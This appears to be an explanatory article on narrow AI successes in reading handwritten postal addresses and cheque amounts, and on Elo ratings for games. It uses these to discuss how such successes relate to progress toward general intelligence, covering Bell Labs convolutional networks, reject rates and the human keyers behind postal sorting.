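# Narrow AI successes in handwriting, face recognition and games, and what they show about progress toward general intelligence

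## What narrow and general mean, and how success is measured

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is a system that performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. Many of the best-known successes of AI since the late 1980s have been narrow. They include machines that read handwritten postcodes and the amounts on cheques, software that identified people's faces in photographs, and programs that beat the best human players at draughts, chess and Go. Researchers still disagree about whether such successes were steps toward general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. They disagree partly about what the systems can do, and partly because people mean different things by "general intelligence" and "progress".

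### Narrow AI and general intelligence

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of narrow AI. It chose its moves by tree search, exploring the positions that sequences of moves lead to. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that such a program outperforms people at chess but cannot apply its ability to unrelated problems, because it lacks the data and architecture to do so. The paper adds that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in clear view of its camera, and that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

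The standard example of general intelligence is a human being, who can hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn the rules of a new card game. Researchers dispute the definition, though, starting with the word "many", because there is no agreed list of the goals and situations that matter, or agreed way to weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that generality is a matter of degree along a very large number of dimensions, and that any single score for it would depend on arbitrary choices by whoever designed the scale. They think using human ability as the standard doesn't help much, because apes presumably have general intelligence too and people tend to change what they count as intelligent. Mastery of chess, for example, looked like a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it.

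*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 position paper, goes further and denies that human intelligence is truly general. On that view, definitions that measure machines against people set too limited a goal and should not use the word "general". This objection has some force against human-based definitions, but Deep Blue is still narrow compared with people. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who would drop the terms "narrow" and "general", accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

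Without a settled definition, people disagree about whether AI has already reached general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes the argument that followed a research team's 2023 claim to have observed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of general intelligence, while other commentators deny that anyone will ever build it. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion arises because speakers use different definitions without saying so.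 Several researchers have proposed formal definitions and tests, but none has won general acceptance.

The models in these recent arguments are mostly general-purpose language models, which are large neural networks that developers first train to predict missing or upcoming words in a vast body of text. Such a model can then follow instructions to do many tasks, such as translating, answering questions or writing computer code, without anyone rebuilding it for each one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider these models more general than the classic narrow systems but arguably still narrower than people, with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses that no typical person has.

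### How a neural network is trained and tested

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a network that reads digits, the input is the brightness of each pixel in a small image, and the output is ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total, and sends the result to the next layer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) liken the weights to knobs that define how the machine turns inputs into outputs.

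Nobody sets these knobs by hand. Training proceeds in small steps:

1. The training program feeds in an example whose correct answer it already has, such as an image with the label "7".
2. It compares the network's scores with the desired ones and computes a single number for the error.
3. For every weight, it works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount.
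4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next examples.

A network with one weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* to give an output *y*, and the error is ½(*y* − *t*)², where *t* is the target. Let the input be 2, the target 1 and the starting weight 0.2. The output is then 0.4 and the error 0.18. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (*y* − *t*) × *x*, or −1.2, so raising the weight will lower the error. If the program subtracts a tenth of the slope from the weight, the weight becomes 0.32, the output rises to 0.64 and the error falls to about 0.065.

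A real network differs mainly in scale. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights and a similar number of labelled examples. Backpropagation finds all the slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. The program usually averages the slopes over a small batch of examples, and repeats the process with many batches until the average error stops falling.

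A low error rate on the training examples is weak evidence of success, because a network with enough weights can fit quirks of those particular examples. Researchers therefore report the score on a separate test set, which they don't use to adjust the weights. For example, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a network that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built at AT&T Bell Laboratories at the end of the 1980s. They trained it on 9,840 digits and tested it on 2,707 others. After thirty passes through the training set, it misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits.

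Even a fair test of this sort covers only new examples of a familiar kind. All the handwritten digits in the Bell Labs experiment, for both training and testing, came from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The 3.4% error rate is a good estimate of how the network would do on more Buffalo mail. It is a less reliable estimate for digits from a country where people write their 1s and 7s differently, and it doesn't measure how well the network would recognize letters of the alphabet.

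### Error rate and reject rate

The error rate is the share of inputs that a system gets wrong. An organisation using a system can let it pass doubtful inputs to a person instead of accepting every answer. The share it passes on is the reject rate. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea of passing on doubtful inputs to work published in 1970.

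To decide which digits to reject, a system needs a measure of its confidence. The Bell Labs team's program used its ten output scores, accepting an answer only if the highest score was above one threshold, the second highest was below another, and the gap between them was wide enough. A scrawl that might be a 4 or a 9 tends to produce two high scores, so the program rejects it. Tightening the thresholds sends more digits to a person and lets fewer mistakes through. Le Cun and colleagues reduced the error rate from 3.4% to 1% by rejecting 5.7% of the whole test set. All the errors were on handwritten rather than printed digits, which works out to an error rate of about 4.6% on handwritten digits alone. Reaching 1% on those meant rejecting 9% of them. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the thresholds using results on the test set itself.

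How many digits to reject depends on costs. Suppose a wrong reading costs a dollar to correct later and a person can check a digit for five cents. It then pays to reject any digit whose reading has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If mistakes cost more or checking costs less, it makes sense to reject more digits. For this reason, Le Cun and colleagues held that a user in a real application cares less about the raw error rate than about how many rejections it takes to reach a given accuracy.

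The arrangement works because people and machines are good at different things. Wilson, Geist and colleagues studied form-reading systems for the US standards agency NIST in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (1996). They observed that a machine does routine work without tiring and attaches a confidence figure to each result almost at once, but does badly on the hardest samples. A person can bring much more knowledge to a hard sample, but tires quickly at full speed. They reported that a well-designed combination can be both cheaper and more accurate than human entry alone.

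Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous inputs, which lie between two answers, from novel inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Rejection based on a network's own confidence scores suits ambiguous inputs fairly well. It is less reliable for novel inputs, because a model can be inaccurate far from its training examples without its scores showing it. For example, a digit reader shown the letter B may well return an 8 with high confidence.

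Published rates also need careful reading because papers divide by different totals. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues) counts errors as a share of the inputs that remain after rejection. For cheque reading, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives results as shares of all cheques, such as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. In that example the machine accepts 51 of every 100 cheques and misreads one, so the error rate among accepted cheques is about 2%.

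A good score on a simplified test may not predict performance on the real task either. NIST ran two comparisons of commercial and research systems. In 1992, on isolated characters, more than half the entrants misread fewer than 5% of digits. In 1994, on answers from real census forms, the systems got between 40% and 80% of the fields wrong, and the best system reduced its error rate to 6.3% only by rejecting half the fields. Many of the same organisations entered both times, yet Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between their error rates in the two tests.

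### Rating players of games

Games call for another kind of measure, because a move seldom comes with a correct answer attached and a win means little without knowing who lost. The usual solution is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score of a game, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In the form that Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out for American tournaments, the expected score of player A against player B is

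expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

where R_a and R_b are the two ratings. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and equal ratings give 0.5. An expected score is not the same as a chance of winning. A player could average 0.91 by winning 91 games in a hundred and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

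After play, the organisers subtract each player's expected score from the actual one, multiply the difference by a constant, and add the result to the player's rating. The less expected the result, the more the rating changes. With a constant of 10, a favourite who is 400 points ahead gains 0.9 points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss.

Real games depart a little from the formula. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, found 836 games between people whose ratings differed by exactly 400 points. The stronger players scored 88.2%, slightly less than the formula predicts. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that strong favourites did better than predicted in games between chess programs. Both deviations are small enough that the measure is still reliable for ordinary use.

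Comparing ratings from different lists is riskier, because a rating describes results against a particular pool of opponents. Glickman and Doan need a conversion rule even between the international and American lists, which turns an international 2500 into an American 2570. Berg's programs had ratings from 2901 to 3496, compared with 2872 for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, but the programs had earned theirs by playing one another. The ratings suggest that the programs were stronger than any person, but they don't show precisely how much stronger, and they measure only chess strength.

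### Three meanings of progress

Error rates and Elo ratings both measure progress as a better score on one task. In 2012, a neural network almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. That score alone was no reason to expect the network to read cheques or play chess well.

Progress can also mean that a method transfers, when people take a design and training procedure that worked on one task and use them to train a new system from scratch on another. The ImageNet winner is also an example of this. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, describe it as basically a convolutional network of the kind that LeCun's group had been developing for many years. Such a network applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. The ImageNet winner reused this design from digit recognition,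 but not the weights trained on digits. In their original paper, Le Cun and colleagues had taken early results on letters as a sign that the method would extend to larger tasks, but their trained digit reader could not have named a letter, because it had only ten outputs. A method may therefore be very general while every system it produces remains narrow. Bengio and colleagues note that training on labelled examples or rewards tends to produce specialised systems, often brittle outside their own domain.

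The remaining possibility is that the trained system itself transfers, so that weights learned on one task help with another. Developers commonly take a network trained on a task with plentiful data and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the few labelled examples they have for a new task. They can test whether anything useful carried over by comparing the result with a network trained on the same few examples from random starting weights. Language models rely unusually heavily on this kind of transfer, because the weights they learn by predicting words are later used for tasks that nobody had specified when training began.

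## Reading handwritten postal addresses

To sort a letter automatically, a machine must convert the address into a number that stands for a place. In the United States that number is the ZIP code. Its basic form has five digits, and its full form has eleven and identifies a single delivery point. Research on reading ZIP codes produced some of the earliest convolutional networks. Other groups built the systems that later sorted handwritten mail, and those systems depended on a large staff to read the addresses that the machines could not.

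### From envelope to barcode

A machine that sorts handwritten mail works through a chain of steps:

1. A camera takes a picture of the envelope, and software looks for the block of writing that gives the destination.
2. Within that block, the software finds the ZIP code.
3. It cuts the ZIP code into single digits.
4. It normalises each digit, which means scaling it to a standard size.
5. A classifier gives each digit a score for every possibility from 0 to 9.
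6. If the scores are clear enough, the machine prints a barcode on the envelope, and later sorting machines read the barcode instead of the handwriting. If not, a person has to read the address.

The early steps are harder than they look. Saldarini (1999), in *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system*, reported that June Eva Peoples, an executive at the software company RAF, considered sloppy handwriting a smaller problem than people writing all over the envelope. Cutting the ZIP code into digits is also difficult, because neighbouring digits often touch and the top bar of a 5 can be detached from the rest. After a bad cut, the classifier receives a fragment, or a digit with part of its neighbour attached.

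The researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories worked mainly on the last three steps. Contractors for the US Postal Service captured the images, found the ZIP codes and separated the digits. The Bell Labs error rates therefore measure only how accurately the system read digits that were already separated.

### The Bell Labs network, layer by layer

*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, described the group's first digit reader, which relied heavily on parts designed by hand. It thinned each stroke to a skeleton and compared every part of the image with 49 small templates for features such as horizontal strokes and the ends of lines. Only the final stage, a small neural network, learned from examples. The system misread about 6% of digits when it had to answer every time. To lower the error rate to 1% on the digits it accepted, it had to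 reject 14%. When the team gave raw pixels to the same kind of classifier, the error rate was at least five times as high. They concluded that a learning network would not succeed without careful engineering of the earlier stages.

Within about a year, the group had a network that learned from the pixels. Le Cun and colleagues still compared small templates with every part of the image, but the network now learned the templates during training. The input was a digit scaled to fit 16 by 16 pixels, in shades of grey from −1 for white to +1 for black. A blank border enlarged the input to 28 by 28 pixels so that the templates could overlap the edge of the digit.

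Each unit in the first layer, H1, receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. It has 25 weights, one for each pixel, and one more adjustable number, called a bias, that it adds to the weighted sum. The next unit uses the same 26 numbers on the patch one pixel over. This operation is a convolution, and the set of weights is a filter. For example, a filter with positive weights down its middle column and negative weights on either side gives a high output wherever the image contains a thin vertical stroke. A filter's outputs from all positions form a grid called a feature map. H1 has four filters, so it produces four maps, each 24 by 24.

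The second layer, H2, averages each block of 2 by 2 units in a map, which halves the map's width and height. A slight shift in a stroke then has less effect on the result. H3 applies new 5 by 5 filters to the averaged maps. Each of its twelve maps draws on one or two maps from H2, so it can respond to combinations of simpler features. H4 averages the H3 maps in the same way. The ten output units each receive all 192 values from H4. During training, the target was +1 for the correct digit's unit and −1 for the other nine.

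The size of the network depends on what one counts. A free parameter is a number that training can set independently. The totals in the table below come from Le Cun and colleagues, and the figures for each layer follow from their description.

| Layer | Arrangement | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| H1, filters | 4 maps of 24 × 24 | 59,904 | 104 |
| H2, averaging | 4 maps of 12 × 12 | 2,880 | 8 |
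| H3, filters | 12 maps of 8 × 8 | 32,768 | 512 |
| H4, averaging | 12 maps of 4 × 4 | 960 | 24 |
| Output | 10 units | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | | 98,442 | 2,578 |

### Why shared weights helped

Without weight sharing, H1 alone would have had 59,904 free parameters, about six for every digit in the training set, and could easily have fitted the quirks of those digits. Sharing also makes better use of each example, because a filter learns from every position at once. A filter that learns to detect a stroke in the top left of one digit can detect the same stroke in the bottom right of another.

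The same group's *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, *Neural Computation*, 1989) describes an earlier network whose figures are easy to confuse with those above. It had 64,660 connections, 9,760 free parameters and no separate averaging layers. The team trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits and tested it on 2,007. It misread 5.0% of the test digits and had to reject 12.1% to reach a 1% error rate.

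For comparison, they trained an ordinary network in which each of 40 hidden units received every pixel. It misread 8.1% of the test digits and had to reject 19.4% to reach the same 1%. The *Neural Computation* paper attributes the convolutional network's success partly to its having fewer free parameters, but the difference here was small, with 9,760 in the convolutional network and 10,690 in the ordinary one. Most of the advantage must have come from how the designers arranged the weights, although the convolutional network also had more layers. The main assumption behind that arrangement is that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. This is true of most images, which helps explain why the design later worked on photographs.

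The group then pruned the network to produce the smaller one in the table, using a method called Optimal Brain Damage to remove parameters that contributed little. The pruned network did slightly better on handwritten digits. It misread 4.6% instead of 5.0%, and had to reject 9% instead of 12.1% to reach a 1% error rate. Its training set also included printed digits, so pruning may not account for the whole improvement.

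The network made about 92 mistakes on the whole test set, including printed digits, for an error rate of 3.4%. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of them to faulty segmentation, the cutting of the ZIP code into digits. In another quarter, the label supplied with the image was wrong, so the network's answer may have been right. Of the remaining 23 or so, some were ambiguous even to people, and the network misread a few for no visible reason. Its error rate on well-cut digits was therefore lower than 3.4%, though a post office would still have had to deal with the badly cut ones.

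### What later methods would have gained

For *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the *Neural Computation* network to find out how much three decades of research would have improved it. Karpathy believed the original Buffalo digits were lost, so he used a random selection from MNIST, a larger public collection of handwritten digits, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and divided into training and test sets of the original sizes. The rebuilt network misread 4.09% of its test digits and the original misread 5.0%, but they were tested on different digits, so the lower error rate doesn't mean the copy was better.

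Karpathy then kept the digits fixed and updated the methods one at a time:

- A modern formula for the training error removed every mistake on the training digits but raised the test error slightly, to 4.38%.
- A newer rule for adjusting the weights brought the test error down to 3.59%.
- Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more varied examples, cut it to 2.19%.
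- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, together with a simpler function inside each unit, cut it to 1.59%.

The number of mistakes fell from 82 to 32, but this took almost four times as much training. The largest gain came from the shifted images, even though weight sharing and reduced resolution already gave the network some tolerance of shifts. More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits, the error rate fell to 2.74% with the original method and 1.25% with the updated methods. These final figures are probably slightly too low, because Karpathy followed the test score while choosing what to change.

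Karpathy observed that researchers in 2022 were still training layered networks by backpropagation, as in 1989, but on a far larger scale. The original training run took three days on a workstation, while his rebuilt version took about 90 seconds on a laptop. Karpathy also tried a miniature transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but could not get it to match the convolutional network at this size. The convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images were probably an advantage because there were only a few thousand digits to learn from.

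### From a digit to a ZIP code

A digit reader is useful to a post office only if it can read whole ZIP codes, and small failure rates for single digits compound over five. If rejections and errors are independent from digit to digit, the network that rejected 9% of handwritten digits and misread 1% of those it accepted would accept all five digits on about 62% of envelopes (0.91⁵). About 5% of the accepted codes would contain at least one wrong digit (1 − 0.99⁵). Out of every hundred envelopes, the machine would therefore pass 38 to a person and misread about three of the remaining 62.

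Assuming that errors on each digit are independent underestimates how many ZIP codes a system will read correctly, because a person with bad handwriting usually writes all five digits badly. Matan, Burges and colleagues measured this effect at Bell Labs, with Postal Service support, in *Multi-Digit Recognition Using A Space Displacement Neural Network*. They trained a system on 6,000 complete ZIP codes and tested it on 3,000 others. It read the five positions correctly 92%, 87%, 87%, 86% and 90% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives 54%, but the system got 66% of the codes entirely right because its mistakes were concentrated on fewer envelopes than chance would predict.

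The same clustering would improve the earlier estimate. In the extreme case, where all the rejected digits fell on the same envelopes and all the errors fell together on others, the machine would accept 91% of codes and misread 1% of those. The rates for real mail lie between the two calculations.

Matan and colleagues also tried to solve the segmentation problem. They ran the convolutional layers across the whole string, without first cutting the code into digits, and the program selected the cuts with the best combined score. Weight sharing made this easy, because a filter that works at every position of a small image also works on a wider one. The approach was fast but less accurate than the group's best system, which generated a few possible cuts in advance.

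Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, reported with some surprise that a very good reader of single characters is not, in general, a good basis for reading several. One difficulty is that cutting the image in the wrong place can produce a convincing digit. For example, the upright stroke of a 4, separated from the rest, looks like a good 1. Training a classifier only on whole digits does not teach it to give such a fragment a low score. Even within handwriting, then, success at one task did not carry over directly to the next.

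### The systems that sorted the mail

The Bell Labs network read digits from stored images in an experiment. Accounts from the Postal Service and its suppliers credit other groups with the systems that read handwritten mail. The belief that the Bell Labs network sorted American mail is a common and easy mistake, because the Postal Service supplied the digits from real envelopes and the abstract of the *Neural Computation* paper describes the method as "successfully applied" to them. That phrase refers to the experiment on stored images.

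The main system, Lockheed Martin's Remote Computer Reader, received images of letters that the first sorting machine had failed to read. Lockheed Martin executive Brian Tanton recalled in Mailing Systems Technology that it read only 2% of handwritten addresses when the programme began in 1995. To improve it, the company partnered in 1996 with the State University of New York at Buffalo, where Sargur Srihari led a research centre on document analysis. The Postal Service was already funding research there, and its support totalled $35 million over 15 years, according to University at Buffalo's *U.S. Postal Service Honors Cedar Staff Members* (1998). In a 1997 conference paper, Srihari and Edward Kuebert, a Postal Service technology manager, described the integration of the Buffalo software.

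Lockheed Martin later brought in Parascript, a company that specialised in handwriting. In Mayer's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, Kuebert credited recent improvements to Buffalo, Lockheed Martin and Parascript. The research institute SRI supplied software for a different machine, the Postal Service's multiline optical reader. According to SRI's *Postal address recognition*, this software located the address block and read words, and the Postal Service deployed it in 1997. None of these accounts mentions Bell Labs. They don't rule out a minor contribution, but they make it unlikely that its 1989 network was sorting the nation's handwritten mail. A later network from the group did go into commercial use, but for reading cheques.

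The Buffalo system used much more of the address than the ZIP code. Down To Earth's *Smart decoder* (1997) described how it read the ZIP code, looked up the area's streets in a database, and matched their names to the handwriting. Choosing among a list of known streets is much easier than reading an unfamiliar word letter by letter. The street name also provides a check on the ZIP code, because if no name on the list resembles the writing, the system may have misread a digit. University at Buffalo's *Commercializing AI Tech* puts the number of possible destinations at 170 million.

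Much of the system's success therefore depended on knowledge that was useful only for delivering American mail. The handwriting recogniser was easier to reuse, and Peoples told Saldarini that RAF's products for reading forms used the same core technology.

Performance improved quickly, though accounts differ on the figures. According to Tanton, the system could read 23% of handwritten addresses in 1997, 52% in 1998 and eventually 89%. But Kuebert dated the 2% starting point to 1997, and Peoples said in early 1999 that the software read handwritten addresses accurately only 30% to 40% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from different ways of counting, since a system can choose an address without being right, or identify the town but not the exact delivery point. *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter* (Govindaraju, 2016) reports that by 2014 machines sorted 98% of handwritten letters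 without manual work. Venu Govindaraju helped to develop the Buffalo system, and Tanton's company sold the reader, so both had an interest in reporting high figures.

The savings were large even when the system failed on most handwritten mail. Peoples estimated that the technology saved at least $90 million in its first year. Partial success was valuable because each letter the machine read was one fewer for a person to process, and the Postal Service already had people to handle the rest.

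Testing such a system took far more work than testing a digit reader. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, proposed a test set of a million handwritten images from at least 120 of the 251 sites that used the reader. People would determine the correct answer for 100,000 of them. By comparison, the Bell Labs team had tested its networks on 2,007 handwritten digits from a single post office. Correct answers could also go out of date, because the Postal Service adds addresses and moves others to new ZIP codes. The testers and the system therefore had to use the same version of the address database.

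### The people behind the machines

When the computers could not read the whole address, the image of the letter went to a remote encoding centre, where staff called keyers typed in the missing parts. In the early system, the sorting machine sprayed a fluorescent barcode on each unread letter so that it could match the letter with its address when the letter went through again about half an hour later.

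The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. According to the Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), the Postal Service expected it to operate for ten years. By 1997 there were 55 centres, and their keyers processed 19 billion images that year. Govindaraju puts the 1997 workforce at 32,000. As the software improved, the Postal Service closed the centres. The 54th closure, in Wichita in 2013, left only Salt Lake City open.

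That centre was still open in 2024, when it had more than 730 employees and processed about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS Link's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). At that rate it would process about 840 million images a year, roughly 4% of the 1997 total. The article reports that Postal Service machines could read fewer than half of all addresses, printed or handwritten, in the 1990s and can now read about 99%. The workforce is smaller partly because the software improved and partly because people send far fewer handwritten letters.

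The remaining work is more varied than the original job. Keyers now handle parcels, change-of-address forms and customs declarations as well as letters. In 2016, computers could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages. Some keyers have also labelled images for use in AI, according to a report from the centre in The Postal Record (2022).

Handwriting is only one reason the machines fail to read some addresses. The Postal Record describes addresses with the lines in the wrong order, often written by overseas senders who don't know the American format, and printed addresses that break in the middle of a number. The centre's manager said that Canada Post had considered using keyers but decided instead to require customers to print their addresses, which simplifies the task for the machines.

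Other envelopes lack the information an address reader needs. A child may write only "Grandma", which neither a machine nor a keyer can trace. One sender addressed a letter to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. The envelope had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office in case somebody there knew the house.

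## Reading the amount on a cheque

In June 1996, American banks began to use a cheque reader built around LeNet-5, a later convolutional network from the Bell Labs group. Banks had automated other parts of cheque handling decades earlier. In the 1950s, SRI developed a sorter for Bank of America that handled about ten cheques a second and made fewer than one error per 100,000. A clerk still had to type in every amount, because it was handwritten.

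### Why a cheque is harder than a digit

An American cheque gives its amount twice, in numerals (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). The AT&T system read only the numerals. These are usually in a standard place on a personal cheque, but the handwriting may be poor. Business cheques usually have printed numerals but no standard layout, and the date, the cheque number or a phrase such as "not to exceed $10,000.00" can look like the amount. LeCun and colleagues note that even people can have trouble finding the right figure. Handwritten cents are another problem because many people write them above a fraction bar, out of line with the dollars.

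These difficulties are connected. Bottou and Le Cun (2005) explain in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* that it is hard to locate the amount without recognising that its characters are mostly digits and form a sensible sum. But the system can't read the characters until it has located them and cut them apart. If it commits to one location and then to one set of cuts, it can't recover from an early mistake.

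The group solved this by keeping many possibilities open and choosing among them at the end. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks* (Bottou, Bengio and LeCun, 1997) calls this design a graph transformer network. A graph here is a set of points joined by one-way links, called arcs. Each arc carries a piece of the image or a character, and a penalty, a number that is low if the guess is good. A path from the start of the graph to the end is one complete guess, and its penalty is the sum of the penalties along it. Each stage of the system takes in a graph and produces a new one.

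### The five stages

**Field location** starts with a single arc that carries the image of the whole cheque. Hand-designed rules pick out rectangles that may contain the amount, and the stage produces one arc for each, with a penalty based on features such as the rectangle's position, size and shape. On Bottou and Le Cun's sample cheque, the candidates include the true amount, "$ *** 3.45", and the $10,000.00 from a "not to exceed" line.

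**Segmentation** cuts the ink in each of these rectangles into pieces, making more cuts than it should need. One rule draws a line down from the top of the rectangle. When the line meets ink, it follows the outline downwards, and if it gets stuck in a hollow, it cuts straight through the ink. This can separate two touching zeros. The stage produces a graph with an arc for every piece, or group of neighbouring pieces, that could be a character. Every path through a rectangle's part of the graph uses all of the rectangle's ink exactly once.

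The **recognition** stage runs LeNet-5 on the image attached to each of those arcs. The network assigns a penalty to each of 95 printable characters and to a "rubbish" class for badly cut fragments and unknown symbols. The stage therefore replaces each arc with 96 arcs, one for each label.

**Composition** combines this enlarged graph with a second graph, the grammar, which contains every well-formed way to write an amount. The program moves through both graphs together, advancing only where the two arcs carry the same character. The resulting graph contains only the paths that spell a valid amount, such as "$3.45" but not "$3.4S".

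**Selection** uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the path with the lowest total penalty. The algorithm works through the graph from the start and keeps only the lowest-penalty path to each point. The characters along the final path are the system's answer. On the sample cheque, $3.45 and $10,000.00 are both valid amounts, so the choice between them depends on the penalties.

### LeNet-5

LeNet-5 has the same general plan as the group's earlier digit readers but is larger. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel image and produces six feature maps, then sixteen, which feed into layers of 120 and 84 units.

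At the output, each character has a fixed target pattern of 84 values, each +1 or −1, that form a crude picture of the character on a 7-by-12 grid. The penalty for a character is the sum of the squared differences between its pattern and the values of the 84 units. Capital O, lowercase o and zero have similar patterns, so an ambiguous circle gets a similar penalty for all three, and the system can use the grammar to choose among them.

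LeCun and colleagues count 60,000 free parameters in the digit-reading version of the network. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, an earlier description of the cheque reader by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, gives about 90,000. The number is higher because that version had 336 units in place of the 84.

### An example with two touching digits

Suppose someone writes $13.00 and the 1 touches the 3. The segmentation stage proposes both splitting the joined ink into two characters and keeping it as one. As one character, it looks a lot like a capital B and slightly like an 8. The penalties below are invented and leave out the other characters, which are clear.

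| Cutting | Reading | Segmentation penalty | Recognition penalty | Total | Valid amount? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Two pieces | 13 | 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One piece | B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| One piece | 8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | Yes |

Without the grammar, the system would output B, which has the lowest total penalty. The grammar rules out B because "$B.00" is not an amount. Of the two remaining readings, 13 has the lower penalty, so the system outputs $13.00. If the system had treated the ink as a single character from the start, the best valid reading would have been $8.00.

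### Training on whole cheques

The group first trained LeNet-5 on 500,000 images of single handwritten and printed characters, and on distorted copies of them. They then trained it further on characters that the system had cut out of cheques and that people had labelled, and taught it to reject badly cut fragments.

Labelling fragments is slow and hard to do consistently, because part of a 4 can look like a 1. Training on whole cheques requires only the correct amount as a label, so nobody has to mark where to separate the digits.

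This training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the system is on a given cheque. The group began by combining the penalties of a set of paths into one number:

C = −ln(sum of e^(−penalty) over the paths)

The loss is C for the paths that spell the correct amount, minus C for all paths that spell any valid amount. In the example, the only correct path has a penalty of 0.9, so its C is 0.9. The two valid paths contribute e^(−0.9), or 0.407, and e^(−1.7), or 0.183. These add up to 0.589, which gives a C of 0.53, so the loss is 0.9 − 0.53 = 0.37.

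The correct reading's share of the sum is 0.407/0.589, or 69%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that share, so it falls towards zero as the share approaches 100%. The slope of the loss is +0.31 for the penalty of 13 and −0.31 for the penalty of 8, so a training step lowers the penalty of 13 and raises that of 8. Backpropagation turns these slopes into changes to LeNet-5's weights. The B has no effect because the grammar has already removed it.

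LeCun and colleagues found faults in simpler losses. If training only lowers the penalty of the correct answer, a network may learn to ignore the image and give every answer a low penalty. If training instead compares the best correct path with the best path overall, learning stops as soon as the correct answer is ahead, however small its lead. With the loss they chose, training continues to widen the gap.

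In practice, this training contributed little to the cheque reader. According to Bottou and Le Cun, the group had only a few thousand images of whole cheques, so they adjusted only the last layer of the network and the scaling of the grammar's penalties. They copied the settings for field location and segmentation from an older, hand-tuned reader. LeCun and colleagues write that global training, meaning training all the stages together, was of "only minor" importance in this task because so few parameters were adjusted.

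Their experiments on words written with an electronic pen support that explanation. With the help of a dictionary, the system misread 4.6% of words before they trained all the parameters together on 3,500 words, and 3.2% afterwards.

### When to pass a cheque to a person

The system also uses the 69% from the example as its confidence in the answer. It does not use the total penalty for this, because totals from different cheques are not comparable. If a bank required 99% confidence, this cheque would go to a clerk. If the recognition penalty for 8 had been 6.0 instead of 1.4, confidence in 13 would have been about 99.5%, and the system would have accepted that answer.

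Banks considered a system worthwhile if it met a modest threshold of reading 50% of cheques correctly and misreading no more than about 1%, with clerks handling the other 49%. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report exactly this result on a natural mixture of business and personal cheques. LeCun and colleagues describe the system as one of the first to cross the threshold on such a mixture.

As with the mail, a machine that did only half the work could pay for itself, but it depended on people to do the other half. Law (2023) argues in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, mainly from postal examples, that using clerks as a backup hid the labour that made the group's commercial systems succeed.

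The group also compared the new system with its predecessor on 646 business cheques that software had classified as machine-printed:

| System | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier reader | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| Graph transformer network | 82% | 17% | 1% |

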